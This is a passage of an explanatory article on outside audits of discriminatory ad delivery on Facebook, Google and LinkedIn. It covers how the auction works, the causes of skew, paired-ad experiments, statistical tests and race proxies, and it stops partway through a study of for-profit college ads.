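# Outside audits of harmful targeting in ad delivery, and what they teach about auditing AI systems

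## How an ad auction chooses viewers, and how it can single out groups unasked

Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, paid Facebook to run real job ads in Britain and did not select viewers by sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw an ad for nursery nurses.

Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Google earn most of their money from advertising. An advertiser usually describes the people it wants to reach and sets a budget, rather than buying a fixed space as it would in a newspaper. The company's software then chooses, one view at a time, which of those people see the ad by predicting who will respond. Outsiders have been testing the results since at least 2013, when Latanya Sweeney showed that Google's ad system was more likely to deliver ads about arrest records for Black names than for white ones. *Into the Unknown*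 (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) treats her finding as the start of the field. In such a test, called an algorithm audit, researchers give a system chosen inputs and infer how it works from the outputs.

### Targeting and delivery

Ad targeting is the advertiser's choice of who is eligible to see an ad. On Facebook, an advertiser can select people by location, language, age, gender or interests, or upload a list of its own customers. Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which eligible people actually see the ad. Delivery matters because hardly any budget covers the whole eligible audience. An employer spending $20 a day can make every adult in the country eligible but will reach only a few thousand of them.

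Journalismfund.eu's *Automated discrimination* describes ad delivery as "another round of targeting" that happens whatever the advertiser wishes. Its journalists bought job ads in France, Germany, Poland, Switzerland and Spain. In all five countries, Facebook showed the childcare ads almost exclusively to women and the truck-driving ads almost exclusively to men. The journalists also saw the effect on Google, though it may have been weaker there.

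Regulation first addressed how advertisers target people. Under a 2019 settlement with American civil rights groups, Meta stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from selecting people by age or gender, and required any target area to have a radius of at least 15 miles. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes these rules and notes that outside researchers had by then raised concerns about skewed delivery even when advertisers chose very broad targeting. The rules limit what advertisers may select, but they don't restrict how the platform chooses viewers from the resulting audience.

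The skew Global Witness found arose in delivery, since nobody had selected on sex. A shortage of women on Facebook cannot explain it, because the nursery ad went overwhelmingly to women. The look of the ads apparently cannot explain it either. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, says in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and ran them with gender-neutral pictures and wording. The pattern also appeared across France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and Britain, where, according to the news site Ekklesia, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic ads and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool-teacher ads. These percentages don't show how the skew arises, so explaining it requires looking at the auction.

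### One auction, step by step

An auction runs each time a space for an ad comes up on somebody's screen. Beforehand, the advertiser has supplied the ad itself, the eligible audience, a budget and an objective, meaning the action it wants to pay for: a click, say, or a purchase, or the installation of an app. As the person scrolls towards the space, Meta's system gathers the ads whose eligible audience includes that person, works out a "total value" for each, and shows the ad with the highest. Meta has published the formula:

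**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for one action. The estimated action rate is the probability that a person shown the ad will take that action. Machine learning models predict it from the person's behaviour on and off Facebook, the content of the ad, the time of day and past interactions between people and ads. The quality score is also a prediction, based on factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether its language is sensational. Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate gives the expected value of showing the ad once, so an advertiser bidding $1 for a click can compete with one bidding $30 for a sale.

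Advertisers can set one term in the formula, the bid, and the platform predicts the other two. But most Meta advertisers give the company a budget and let it bid for them, person by person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta's models then control every term, and the advertiser learns neither the individual bids nor the cost of reaching each user. Advertisers can cap their bids, but Ali (2023) notes in *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising* that caps are hard to set well without knowing how the auction is going. A pacing multiplier also raises or lowers an ad's standing so that its budget runs out neither too early nor too late.

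Google also uses an auction, as Meta does. For display ads, which appear on other companies' websites, the auction ranks ads by bid, campaign goals and quality score, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*. The prediction models and the auction together can be called a delivery optimizer, a system that chooses viewers to achieve a set goal, such as clicks or sales.

Such an auction can split an audience. Suppose a job ad bids $1 per click, its quality score is zero, and the models predict that 2% of men and 1% of women who see it will click. Showing the ad to a man is then worth $1 × 0.02, or 2 cents, and showing it to a woman is worth 1 cent. If one rival ad is worth 1.5 cents per view regardless of the viewer, the job ad wins every auction for a man and none for a woman, so a twofold difference in predicted clicks excludes women entirely.

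Rival ads vary from auction to auction, and the job ad wins whenever it is worth more than the rival. If the rival's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3 cents, the job ad wins 2/3 of the auctions for men and 1/3 of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women scrolling, two-thirds of the ad's viewers are then men, which matches the twofold difference in clicks. The closer rivals' values cluster around the ad's own, the more the auction magnifies that difference. If they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5 cents, the ad wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women, a ratio of three to one.

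The example is simplified, since the models actually score individuals. A woman who has often clicked on vehicle repair content could easily outscore most men for a mechanic's job ad. A gap between the sexes appears in the audience when men's and women's scores differ on average.

### Why audiences skew

Skew is a difference between the make-up of an ad's viewers and a stated baseline, such as the eligible audience or the viewers of a matched ad. Corpus and Koenecke name three main causes: predicted relevance, competition, and existing differences in how readily groups respond. A feedback loop can compound all three.

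**Predicted relevance.** The 1% and 2% in the example are forecasts, which can be wrong about a group. Meta acknowledges that a model trained on data that is not diverse enough could underrate a group's interest in some kind of ad and so deliver too few of those ads to it. Meta says it removes features that use protected characteristics, where it finds them, from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads in the United States and Canada. But Meta also acknowledges in its paper that skew can arise in a system with no explicit dependence on demographics. This can happen because the pages people follow and the ads they click are often a fair guide to their sex and age. In Europe the models may use sex directly. According to the complainants' account, which Bannor gave to Anadolu Agency, Meta accepted at a Dutch hearing that delivery draws on age, interests, location and gender.

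Competition among advertisers can skew an ad's audience even when the forecasts for men and women are identical. Suppose both are 2% likely to click, but other advertisers pay more to reach women, so rival bids are worth anything from 0 to 3 cents for a man and from 0 to 4 cents for a woman. The job ad wins 67% of the men and 50% of the women, and 57% of its viewers are men. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported a real case in 2019. Their ads for careers in science and technology were meant to be gender-neutral but went more to men because, according to Corpus and Koenecke, women were more expensive to reach. Women in that study were more likely than men to click, so price can outweigh a difference in response that favors the other group.

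The advertiser's bid and budget also affect who sees the ad. In the example where rival bids range from 0 to 3 cents, doubling the bid to $2 per click lets the ad reach every man and 67% of the women, which cuts the male share of viewers from 67% to 60%. At $3 per click, the ad reaches everyone and the skew disappears. A small budget tends to have the same effect as a low bid. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) found that changing only the budget changed the balance of men and women among an ad's viewers.

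Skew may also reflect real differences in how groups respond to an ad. If women do click on the ad half as often, the forecast of 1% is correct, and a better model would produce the same skew or a more consistent one. Corpus and Koenecke cite work by Baumann and colleagues showing that, where groups respond at different rates, forcing equal delivery lowers the system's performance even if its predictions are perfect. Facebook has also told its customers that more relevant ads often cost less. Skew therefore has a respectable defence, which is that people get ads they care about and advertisers waste less money. But a click rate measures interest in an ad, not who could do the job or who would gain most from hearing about it. People's circumstances also shape their interest. Meta's own example is of women who see few role models in physics and so show less interest in physics careers. Skewed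 delivery also means that some women who would have clicked on the ad never see it.

**Feedback.** The platform uses past clicks to train its next predictions. In the earlier example with a single rival worth 1.5 cents, if the forecast for women is wrong and their true click rate is also 2%, the ad still never reaches women, so their clicks can't correct the forecast. The models can still correct it by learning from women's responses to similar ads, or the platform can show some ads at random to gather evidence. Without such evidence, the error persists. Feedback also affects individuals, so someone who clicks on one dubious offer can expect to see more.

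Even Meta found these causes too difficult to tell apart. It lists competition, surges in traffic and chance alongside demographic patterns as possible sources of a skewed audience. It therefore designed its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to work regardless of the cause. VRS brings the audiences of certain ads closer to the make-up of the eligible audience. An outsider who wants to attribute a skew to the prediction models has to design a test that rules out the other explanations.

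### When skew does harm

Most skew in ad delivery is harmless, such as men seeing more ads for beard trimmers. Skew becomes harmful targeting when delivery keeps opportunities from a group or concentrates damaging offers on it. This harm takes several forms, which require different evidence.

One harm is withheld opportunity, when someone never hears about a job, flat, loan or public service. The people affected have almost no way of noticing, since they can't see which ads they weren't shown. American law bars discrimination in housing, employment and credit, but the same harm can occur well outside those fields. Corpus and Koenecke point to a California campaign for a nutrition benefit whose ads consistently under-reached Spanish speakers, who are among the people such a programme most needs to reach.

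When an ad promotes a scam or a worthless course, the group that sees more of it is harmed and the group left out is protected, the opposite of what happens with a good offer. A finding that an ad went mostly to one group is therefore hard to interpret until somebody has judged whether the offer is good or bad. That judgement can be contentious, because a high-interest loan may hurt one borrower and help another.

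When ad delivery exploits a vulnerability, it does so person by person. The trait that makes someone likely to respond also makes the ad dangerous to them. Ali gives the example of weight-loss ads and a person with an eating disorder. If the disorder makes that person linger and click, a system built to find responsive viewers will keep showing them the ads. Ali's review of earlier research links this kind of repeated exposure to distress and a loss of autonomy. This is also the form of harm that ordinary statistics are most likely to miss. People with eating disorders, gambling problems, or new debts are scattered across every age group and both sexes, so a breakdown of the audience by age and sex can look balanced while the ad is going to the people it is most likely to harm.

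### What "emergent" does and does not imply

A skew is emergent when it results from optimizing for another goal and nobody specified it. In the worked example, optimizing for clicks skewed delivery toward men, though nobody had specified a preference for them.

Sometimes the outcome contradicts what the advertiser asked for. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state government agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. Women were under-represented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, the ads nevertheless went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. No one at the agency intended this, and there is no sign that anyone at Google did.

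Anybody who has the formula and the two click rates can work out the 67/33 split before the ad runs, and Corpus and Koenecke call skewed delivery an expected feature of platforms that route ads by predicted response. Meta's 2023 paper dates the outside warnings about the company's own delivery to around 2019. From then on the company knew about the skew, though "emergent" still describes how it arises. Calling the skew emergent also doesn't settle the question of intent for good, because a company can discover a side effect, find it profitable and decide to leave it alone, and the audience figures will look the same as if it had never noticed.

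Two European equality bodies have found that an ad system can discriminate without being instructed to. Both relied on indirect discrimination, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on a complaint based on the Global Witness tests. Carlotta Dotto of CNN reported that the Institute found Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and said Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the Institute held that the tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination, that Meta failed to rebut it, and that Meta has a duty of care to look for stereotyping in its algorithm and neutralise it. The French Defender of Rights made a similar finding of indirect sex discrimination on October 10, 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French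 rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the company disputes it.

Bannor says the tests in the Dutch case had found that the ads went more to some age groups than to others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. A measured skew is evidence for a legal or moral claim, but the claim still needs an argument for why that particular skew is wrong.

### What an outsider can see

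A black-box audit uses only the inputs and outputs available to an ordinary user or customer. Imana and colleagues limit themselves to what any regular advertiser can do, partly so that others can repeat their tests. This restriction leaves auditors three places to look.

Meta's reports to advertisers give the number of impressions (how many times the ad appeared), the reach (how many different people saw it), the clicks and the money spent. A thousand impressions may mean that a thousand people saw the ad once, or that a hundred people each saw it ten times. Advertisers can break the figures down by age, gender and location, but not by race, so anyone studying race has to measure it indirectly. Google sorts viewers into male, female and unknown, and the unknown group is not a random sample. Corpus and Koenecke note that people with few traces online, who tend to be poorer, are more likely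 to be in it. The reports leave out the predicted click rates and the competing ads that beat the advertiser's ad in the auction.

Facebook users can click a "Why am I seeing this?" button next to each ad to see which of the advertiser's targeting choices they match, but not the advertiser's full specification. The button is useful for studying delivery mainly because it can help rule out the advertiser's targeting as the cause of a skewed audience. If the advertiser did not target older people and older people still see far more of the ad, the platform's selection becomes a more likely explanation.

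Meta's Ad Library is a public archive of every ad now running on its services, and it keeps political ads after they stop. Anyone can use it to confirm that an ad exists and find out who paid for it. Meta discloses more about the people who saw an ad in some countries, and for some types of ad, than in others.

Auditors have built three main designs on these materials:

- **Paired ads:** a researcher buys two ads that run at the same time, to the same audience and with the same budget, but differ in one chosen respect, and compares who saw each.
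- **Sock puppets:** a researcher or a program runs accounts that imitate certain kinds of user, and records the ads each account receives. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) lists this among the methods that auditors have used on TikTok.
- **Data donation:** real users pass researchers a record of what they were shown.

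## Paired ads and the platform's own part in skew

Paired ads grew out of a test that used only one ad. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) bought the same Facebook ad in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). All adults in each country were eligible to see the ad, but Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. The gap was proportionally widest among people aged 35 to 44, with the ad appearing about 412,000 times to men and 284,000 times to women.

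### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker looked for the cause by elimination. Women clicked on 0.167% of the ads they saw and men on 0.131%, so a system built to find clicks would not have dropped women for lack of interest. Women made up more than half of Facebook's active users, so a shortage of women there could not be the cause. Local attitudes didn't seem to explain the gap either, since the shortfall in women reached was much the same in countries that scored well on World Bank measures of women's schooling, employment and legal equality.

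The remaining explanation was price. Facebook at the time suggested bids to advertisers for each age group and sex. Its suggestions averaged 45 cents overall and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. Other advertisers had a reason to pay more to reach women. In one online retailer's records, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put something in their basket. The STEM website offered the same maximum per click for everybody, usually 20 cents, so it would have lost more of the auctions for women. Tucker argued in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that the same economics would apply to ads for housing, insurance or jobs in banking.

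The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers never saw the rival bids, and the website paid about 12 cents a click for both men and women. They attribute the equal price to the website's fixed maximum bid, which would win the cheaper auctions and lose the rest. They call their evidence on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive".

The click-rate evidence also has a weakness, because Facebook chose which women saw the ad. If its system predicted that most women were unlikely to click and showed the ad only to the few it rated most likely to, those few would click often. A high click rate among women is therefore compatible with a model that underestimates how likely women in general are to click.

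Price can't fully explain the skew. *STEM and teens* (Cecere, Jean and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with ads to high-school students in which girls received 24 fewer impressions than boys on average, although girls and boys cost the same to reach.

Lambrecht and Tucker also tried the obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook rejected the ads because its rules against discrimination barred job ads from excluding either sex.

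### What the second ad adds

Ali and colleagues ran ads side by side and compared their audiences. This was a controlled experiment because the ads differed only in, for example, the picture or the job on offer. Any settings the ads shared could not explain a difference in audience.

| What the two ads share | What it rules out as the reason for different audiences |
|---|---|
| Eligible audience | The advertiser's targeting, or a shortage of one group on the platform |
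| Start and end times | Differences in who is online at particular hours |
| Budget and bidding method | More money to spend on expensive viewers |
| Objective, such as link clicks | A search for likely clickers for one ad and likely buyers for the other |

The two ads also face the same competition because they enter auctions for the same people during the same hours. If shops are paying extra to reach women that day, reaching them costs more for both ads. Either audience may still be lopsided, so an auditor compares the two and treats only the gap between them as evidence. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes this comparison as the only known way to separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from those of market forces and timing. It argues that the earlier single-ad audits were not enough for regulators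 to bring discrimination claims.

A researcher's own ads can compete with each other for the same users. Ali and colleagues therefore generated 20 lists of a million random phone numbers and uploaded them to Facebook, which matched each list to roughly 220,000 users. They could then run copies of an ad to separate but similar audiences. They repeated some experiments with all American adults eligible to see the ads and found equivalent skews, so competition among their own ads seems to have had little effect.

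### How large a gap has to be

Chance alone will make two audiences differ slightly. The usual check is a two-proportion test, which compares the observed gap with the gap that chance would typically produce:

**Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is the share of women in both audiences combined. Suppose each ad reaches 1,000 people, and women are 55% of one audience and 45% of the other. The combined share is 50%, so Z is 0.10 divided by √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.002), or about 4.5. Ali and colleagues used a threshold of 2.58 in either direction. If the platform treated the ads alike, Z would fall beyond that threshold by chance in only about one in a hundred tests.

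With 100 people per ad, the same ten-point gap gives a Z of 1.4, which chance could easily produce. With 10,000 per ad, a gap of just two points gives a Z of 2.8 and passes the test, though few people would call so small a gap harmful. A high Z means chance alone is unlikely to have produced the gap, but the auditor still has to judge whether the gap is big enough to matter.

Running many comparisons raises the risk of a false alarm. Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, which makes 55 pairs, so they also applied a threshold 55 times stricter (a Z of about 3.7). Most pairs still exceeded this threshold. Ali and colleagues counted people reached rather than impressions.

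The formula also treats each viewer as an independent draw, which is doubtful in an ad auction because a single automated judgement about an ad can affect its whole run. Repeated runs and several versions of each ad are a better safeguard than a high Z from one pair.

### Budgets, words and pictures

Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which Facebook showed millions of times. To test whether price could explain the skew, they first ran an identical ad, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The ad's viewers were over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. With all American adults eligible, the correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88. Since only the budget had changed, the market can evidently skew who sees an ad by itself, as Lambrecht and Tucker had suspected.

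The researchers then kept the budget the same and varied the ad. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and an ad for cosmetics reached one that was over 90% female. To find out which part of the ad caused this, they reduced both to a blank picture and a link, and the audiences became 48% and 40% male, respectively. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but restoring the picture brought back the full skew. When they swapped the two ads' pictures and left the text in place, the skew shrank but didn't disappear.

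When ads differ in content, the controls don't rule out one other explanation for skew. If the system predicts that everybody is more likely to click on one ad, that ad's total value in the auction rises, and it can win viewers who cost more to reach, much as it would with a bigger budget. The share of women in its audience could then change without any prediction specific to women. The budget experiment gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. A fiftyfold change in budget moved the share of men by somewhat more than ten percentage points, while changing the ad from bodybuilding to cosmetics moved it by more than 65.

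### Pictures that only software could see

The skew does not appear to have come from viewers' clicks. If Facebook had first shown a cosmetics ad to everyone and then adjusted because more women clicked, the skew would have developed over time, but it was present from the start of each run. Ali and colleagues also swapped the pictures on live ads after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing the ads had reversed, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

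A cleaner test used pictures that people couldn't see. The researchers chose five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made a copy of each that was about 98% transparent. The copies looked like white squares on a screen, but their files still contained the picture data. The researchers confirmed how the copies looked by sending the ads to themselves. They then ran the ten originals, the ten transparent copies and five blank images at the same time, with the same headline, text and link.

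When all American adults were eligible to see the ads, audiences were roughly 60% male for the "male" pictures and roughly 45% male for the "female" ones. The transparent copies had much the same audiences as the visible originals. Z was over 10 for the difference between the transparent male and female pictures. The gap was only about four percentage points when the researchers used their phone-number lists, perhaps because the smaller audience gave the system fewer people to choose from.

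Viewers saw only a white square, so they couldn't have responded to the picture hidden in the file. Men and women might click on white squares at different rates, but that difference would be the same for every transparent ad. The system that sorted the audiences must have had access to the image data, which strongly suggests that Facebook's software classified the pictures automatically and used the result to choose viewers. The researchers had also set these ads to reach as many people as possible, so the skew arose even though they hadn't asked Facebook to seek clicks.

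The test shows that the viewers of these ads didn't create the skew by reacting to what they saw. The system had presumably learned from earlier users which pictures men and women tend to like, so human behaviour is still relevant. The test does not show how the classifier worked.

### Measuring race when the platform does not report it

Facebook's reports don't cover race, so Ali and colleagues used region as a proxy. North Carolina publishes voter records that include each voter's name, address and race. From these records, the researchers built a list of 400,000 white voters from the areas around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham, and 400,000 Black voters from other parts of the state, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Only people on the list could see the ad, and everyone on it from Raleigh was white. The researchers could therefore count every viewer Facebook reported in Raleigh as white,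 even though Black people also live there.

But regions also differ in other ways, so the researchers made a reversed list to separate race from place, with Black voters from the first set of areas and white voters from the second. Suppose that people around Raleigh use Facebook more and supply 60% of an ad's viewers, whatever their race. The audience then looks 60% white with the original list and 40% white with the reversed one, which averages to 50%. If both lists produce an audience that is 60% white, geography can't be the reason.

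About 10% of ad deliveries fell outside the chosen areas, probably because some voters had moved or were travelling. The researchers could not assign a race to those viewers. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) cut this loss to under 1% by using two whole states, Florida and North Carolina. They also ran every ad in both directions.

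Only a few American states publish voters' race. Elsewhere, auditors can estimate it from surname and neighbourhood using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Imana and colleagues checked BISG against 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. When they labelled people as Black if the estimated probability exceeded 50%, about 47% of those labelled Black were white. Raising the cut-off to 70% lowered that share to 38% but left more people out.

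Such errors make skew look smaller than it is. Suppose an ad reaches 11.3% of the eligible white people and 8.7% of the eligible Black people, while a neutral comparison ad reaches 10% of both. With accurate lists of equal size, Black people make up 43.5% of the first ad's viewers and 50% of the second's, a gap of 6.5 points. Suppose instead that half the people on the "Black" list are really white and 15% of those on the "white" list are really Black, close to the error rates in North Carolina. The first ad then reaches 10% of the "Black" list and 10.9% of the "white" list, and the measured gap falls to 2.2 points.

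Imana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, labelling errors make a real skew look smaller but never make one appear where none exists. A skew found with inferred race is therefore probably an underestimate, and finding no skew is weak evidence that there is none. The proof assumes that the delivery system responds to people's actual race, or to behaviour correlated with it, independently of the errors in the labels. A system that relied heavily on the same neighbourhood data as BISG might violate that assumption.

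The researchers also offer a correction that uses the known error rates to estimate the true audience from the reported one. In simulations, it detected skews that the ordinary test missed, especially when each ad reached only several hundred people. They have not yet tried it on real ads.

### Jobs and homes

For their job ads, Ali and colleagues paired each of eleven occupations with five pictures, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene with nobody in it. All 55 ads ran for the same 24 hours and linked to listings on a real job site. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. Everyone eligible for the lumber ad was also eligible for the taxi ad, so rival advertisers' demand for particular groups can't explain differences this large.

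The figures on sex are more reliable than those on race. The job ads used a list with white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from the other, and were not also run on a list with the areas swapped. If people around Wilmington were more interested in lumber work, that would look like a racial skew. The researchers warn of this problem in explaining why they ran their housing ads with both lists.

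Those housing ads offered homes to rent or buy, at the cheap or luxury end of the market. Black people made up about 73% of the viewers of the luxury rental ads and 51% of the viewers of the ads for cheap houses to buy. A generic ad with a link to Google, run at the same time, had an audience that was roughly 72% Black. The luxury rental ads nearly matched that share, while the ads for cheap houses fell well below it. An auditor who assumed that a fair audience would be half Black would have suspected Facebook of steering luxury rentals towards Black users and missed the skew in the ads for cheap houses.

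These comparisons show that Facebook's system treated the ads differently because of their content, but they don't show whether its predictions were accurate. Fewer women than men may want logging jobs or have the experience for them, so later auditors paired jobs that require the same qualifications.

### The person in the picture

Since pictures had so much influence, Kaplan and colleagues studied the effect of changing only the person shown in the ad. They bought 100 stock photographs, balanced by age, sex and race, and paired each with the same text promoting a guide to careers in project management. On average, the audience was 73.8% Black for ads that pictured Black people and 56.3% Black for ads that pictured white people.

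Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and expression. The researchers therefore used an image generator, StyleGAN, to produce versions of the same invented face that varied in age, sex or race while the rest of the picture stayed almost the same. Ads showing Black adult faces reached an audience that was 81% Black, compared with 50% for ads showing white adult faces. The control was imperfect because changing a face from male to female also tended to widen its smile.

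Facebook showed ads with pictures of children more to women. Men made up 57% of the audience for photographs of teenage girls, and men aged 55 and over received a disproportionate share of the ads that pictured young women. Facebook was therefore not simply matching viewers to people who looked like them. All these ads linked to the same careers guide, and the researchers neither wanted to reach older men in particular nor chose settings that targeted them.

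Employers often choose pictures to show what kind of workplace they run, and that choice can affect who sees their job ads. In one pair of job ads that differed only in the person shown, the audience was 56% white for one version and 29% white for the other. A company that pictures a Black employee to signal that everyone is welcome may reach more Black applicants and far fewer white ones. A company that always pictures white staff may narrow its audience without knowing it. American advertisers can't correct the balance by selecting viewers directly, because Facebook has removed those options for job ads.

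Optimization can also affect which pictures an advertiser pays for. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) reports tests of a Meta feature that divides one budget among several ads. With the feature off, four versions of a picture each received a quarter of the money. With it on, the versions that showed light skin received 83% of the money in a set labelled "flowers", although viewers liked the light and dark versions equally often (about 26%). In another set, "hands", the money split almost evenly between light and dark skin. A feature that moves money towards early winners could turn a chance lead into a large difference, so these two sets alone don't show a consistent preference for lighter skin.

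### How far the results carry

Paired ads can show that a platform's system skews delivery in a particular test, but they give little evidence of how common such skew is. Ali and colleagues wrote their own ads and picked occupations with strong stereotypes. They note that their results for lumber jobs may not hold for all lumber job ads. Real employers use other pictures and budgets, and may optimize for completed applications instead of clicks. Kaplan and colleagues found that the skews persisted in realistic job ads but were smaller than in ads that showed only a face. A survey of real advertisers' campaigns would need data that the platform holds.

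The findings on race have an even narrower base, because they come from registered voters in North Carolina and Florida whose records list them as Black or white. They provide little evidence about Hispanic or Asian Americans and none about race in other countries. Facebook's reports on sex likewise cover men and women and group everyone else together.

The company under audit also supplies the counts, and auditors can't check them independently. An error that affects both ads equally will largely cancel out when the auditor compares them, but one that affects the ads differently could look like skew or hide it. The company can also change what it reports. In 2016, Lambrecht and Tucker collected figures on the price of reaching men and women, but Facebook has since changed its reporting so that outsiders can no longer easily gather the same data.

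## Paired ads for jobs and colleges

An ad for a mechanic's job that reaches mostly men may be reaching the people most likely to be trained mechanics. When Global Witness published its British results, Facebook replied that its system tries to serve people "ads they will be most interested in". Ali and colleagues advertised very different jobs, so their results can't rule out that differences in training or interest explain who saw each ad.

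Title VII, the American law against job discrimination, lets advertisers show a preference based on "bona fide occupational qualifications", the requirements a person must meet to do the job. It is unclear whether the law covers ad platforms, but if it does, a platform could argue that an ad's skewed audience only reflects who is qualified. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed a test to address that argument in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021).

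### The same work at two companies

The researchers advertised pairs of openings for the same kind of work, with one at a company or in a trade that had many more women than the other. Each person in the audience should be about equally qualified for both jobs, so qualifications can't explain why one ad reaches more women. But a model trained on past behaviour might have learned which employer tends to attract women.

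| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers are women) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% of sales staff across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% of sales staff across jewellery stores) |

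In February 2021, the researchers ran each pair of ads on both Facebook and LinkedIn, repeating the test with each of three audiences drawn from North Carolina voter records. Each audience had roughly equal numbers of men and women. The ads linked to real vacancies and showed a company logo or a photograph of an office, to avoid pictures that might appeal more to one sex. Each ad had a budget of $50.

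On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew that matched the existing workforces. The ads for Instacart, Netflix and Reeds were shown to a larger share of women than the ads paired with them. For the sales jobs, Z was at least 11, compared with a significance threshold of 1.96. With 5,000 impressions per ad, a Z of 11 would mean a gap of about 11 percentage points.

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew. The ninth, for the sales jobs, just passed the threshold with a Z of 2.15. That could easily be chance, since nine independent tests at this threshold have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm.

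The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence than the Facebook one. LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers inferred it from each viewer's county, much as Ali and colleagues had inferred race from region. LinkedIn also hides the location of viewers in counties where very few people saw the ad, which removed 31% to 44% of the impressions in one audience.

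For the delivery jobs, that audience yielded 474 usable impressions for Domino's, 49% of them women, and 426 for Instacart, 54% of them women. The five-point gap is in the same direction as the gender difference between the two workforces, but with samples of this size, a gap must be about 6.5 points to pass the test, so the audit could have missed a modest skew on LinkedIn. The Nvidia and Netflix ads showed almost no gap in the same audience, at 53% women each.

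LinkedIn also ranks ads by predicted relevance, so its results suggest that predicting relevance doesn't inevitably produce a skew as clear as Facebook's. But the audit can't show why the platforms differed. LinkedIn may have less data on its users' habits, or may do less to optimize each ad.

The jobs in each pair are also similar, not identical. Selling cars requires different knowledge from selling jewellery, and a chip designer and a streaming service may want different kinds of engineers. The Domino's figure comes from a British report on the company's pay, although the ads ran in North Carolina. An error in that figure would weaken the explanation that Facebook had learned from the existing workforce, but it would not create a skew.

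### Changing the advertiser's goal

The first round of ads used the conversion objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to take an action such as applying for the job. A platform could attribute any resulting skew to the employer's choice of that objective. The researchers therefore repeated the Facebook tests with the reach objective, under which the platform tries to show the ad to as many people as possible.

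The skew became smaller but did not disappear. Each type of job had three comparisons, and all still showed a significant gap except one for drivers and one for sales staff. The two rounds used different audiences at different times, so the comparison between objectives is less reliable than the comparison between two ads in a pair.

The result weakens the defence that skew just gets employers more applicants, since an employer who chooses reach has not asked the platform to find likely applicants. It also affects who might be legally responsible for the skew. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from liability for content that advertisers publish. Legal scholars have suggested that it might also protect a platform when an advertiser's chosen objective causes the skew. Imana and colleagues argue that the platform is responsible if the skew persists when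 the advertiser asks only for reach. Even when the advertiser chooses conversion, they say, the platform may be responsible, because it decides how its system pursues that goal and knows that the ad is for a job.

### For-profit and public colleges

The same design can test whether a platform steers people towards a damaging offer. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, compared for-profit colleges' ads with public colleges' ads. Black students are 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. For-profit colleges have also historically disproportionately targeted racial minorities in recruitment.

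An ad for an online degree might reach more Black people because more of them want to study online. That interest should raise the Black share of the audience for both colleges in a pair, so it can't explain a difference between the two audiences. To make the offers comparable, the researchers chose colleges with part-time online degrees and acceptance rates of about half or more. They paired Strayer University with Colorado State University, American InterContinental University with Fort Hays State University, and Monroe College with Arizona State University. Strayer's students were 79% Black and Colorado State's were 7% Black, the largest contrast among the three pairs.

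The ads ran on Meta's services between April 2023 and April 2024, each for 24 hours with a budget of $50. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. The researchers ran every pair a second time with the regions swapped, to separate the effect of race from that of location. In the first set, the headlines differed only in the college's name, and the pictures showed a campus or logo.

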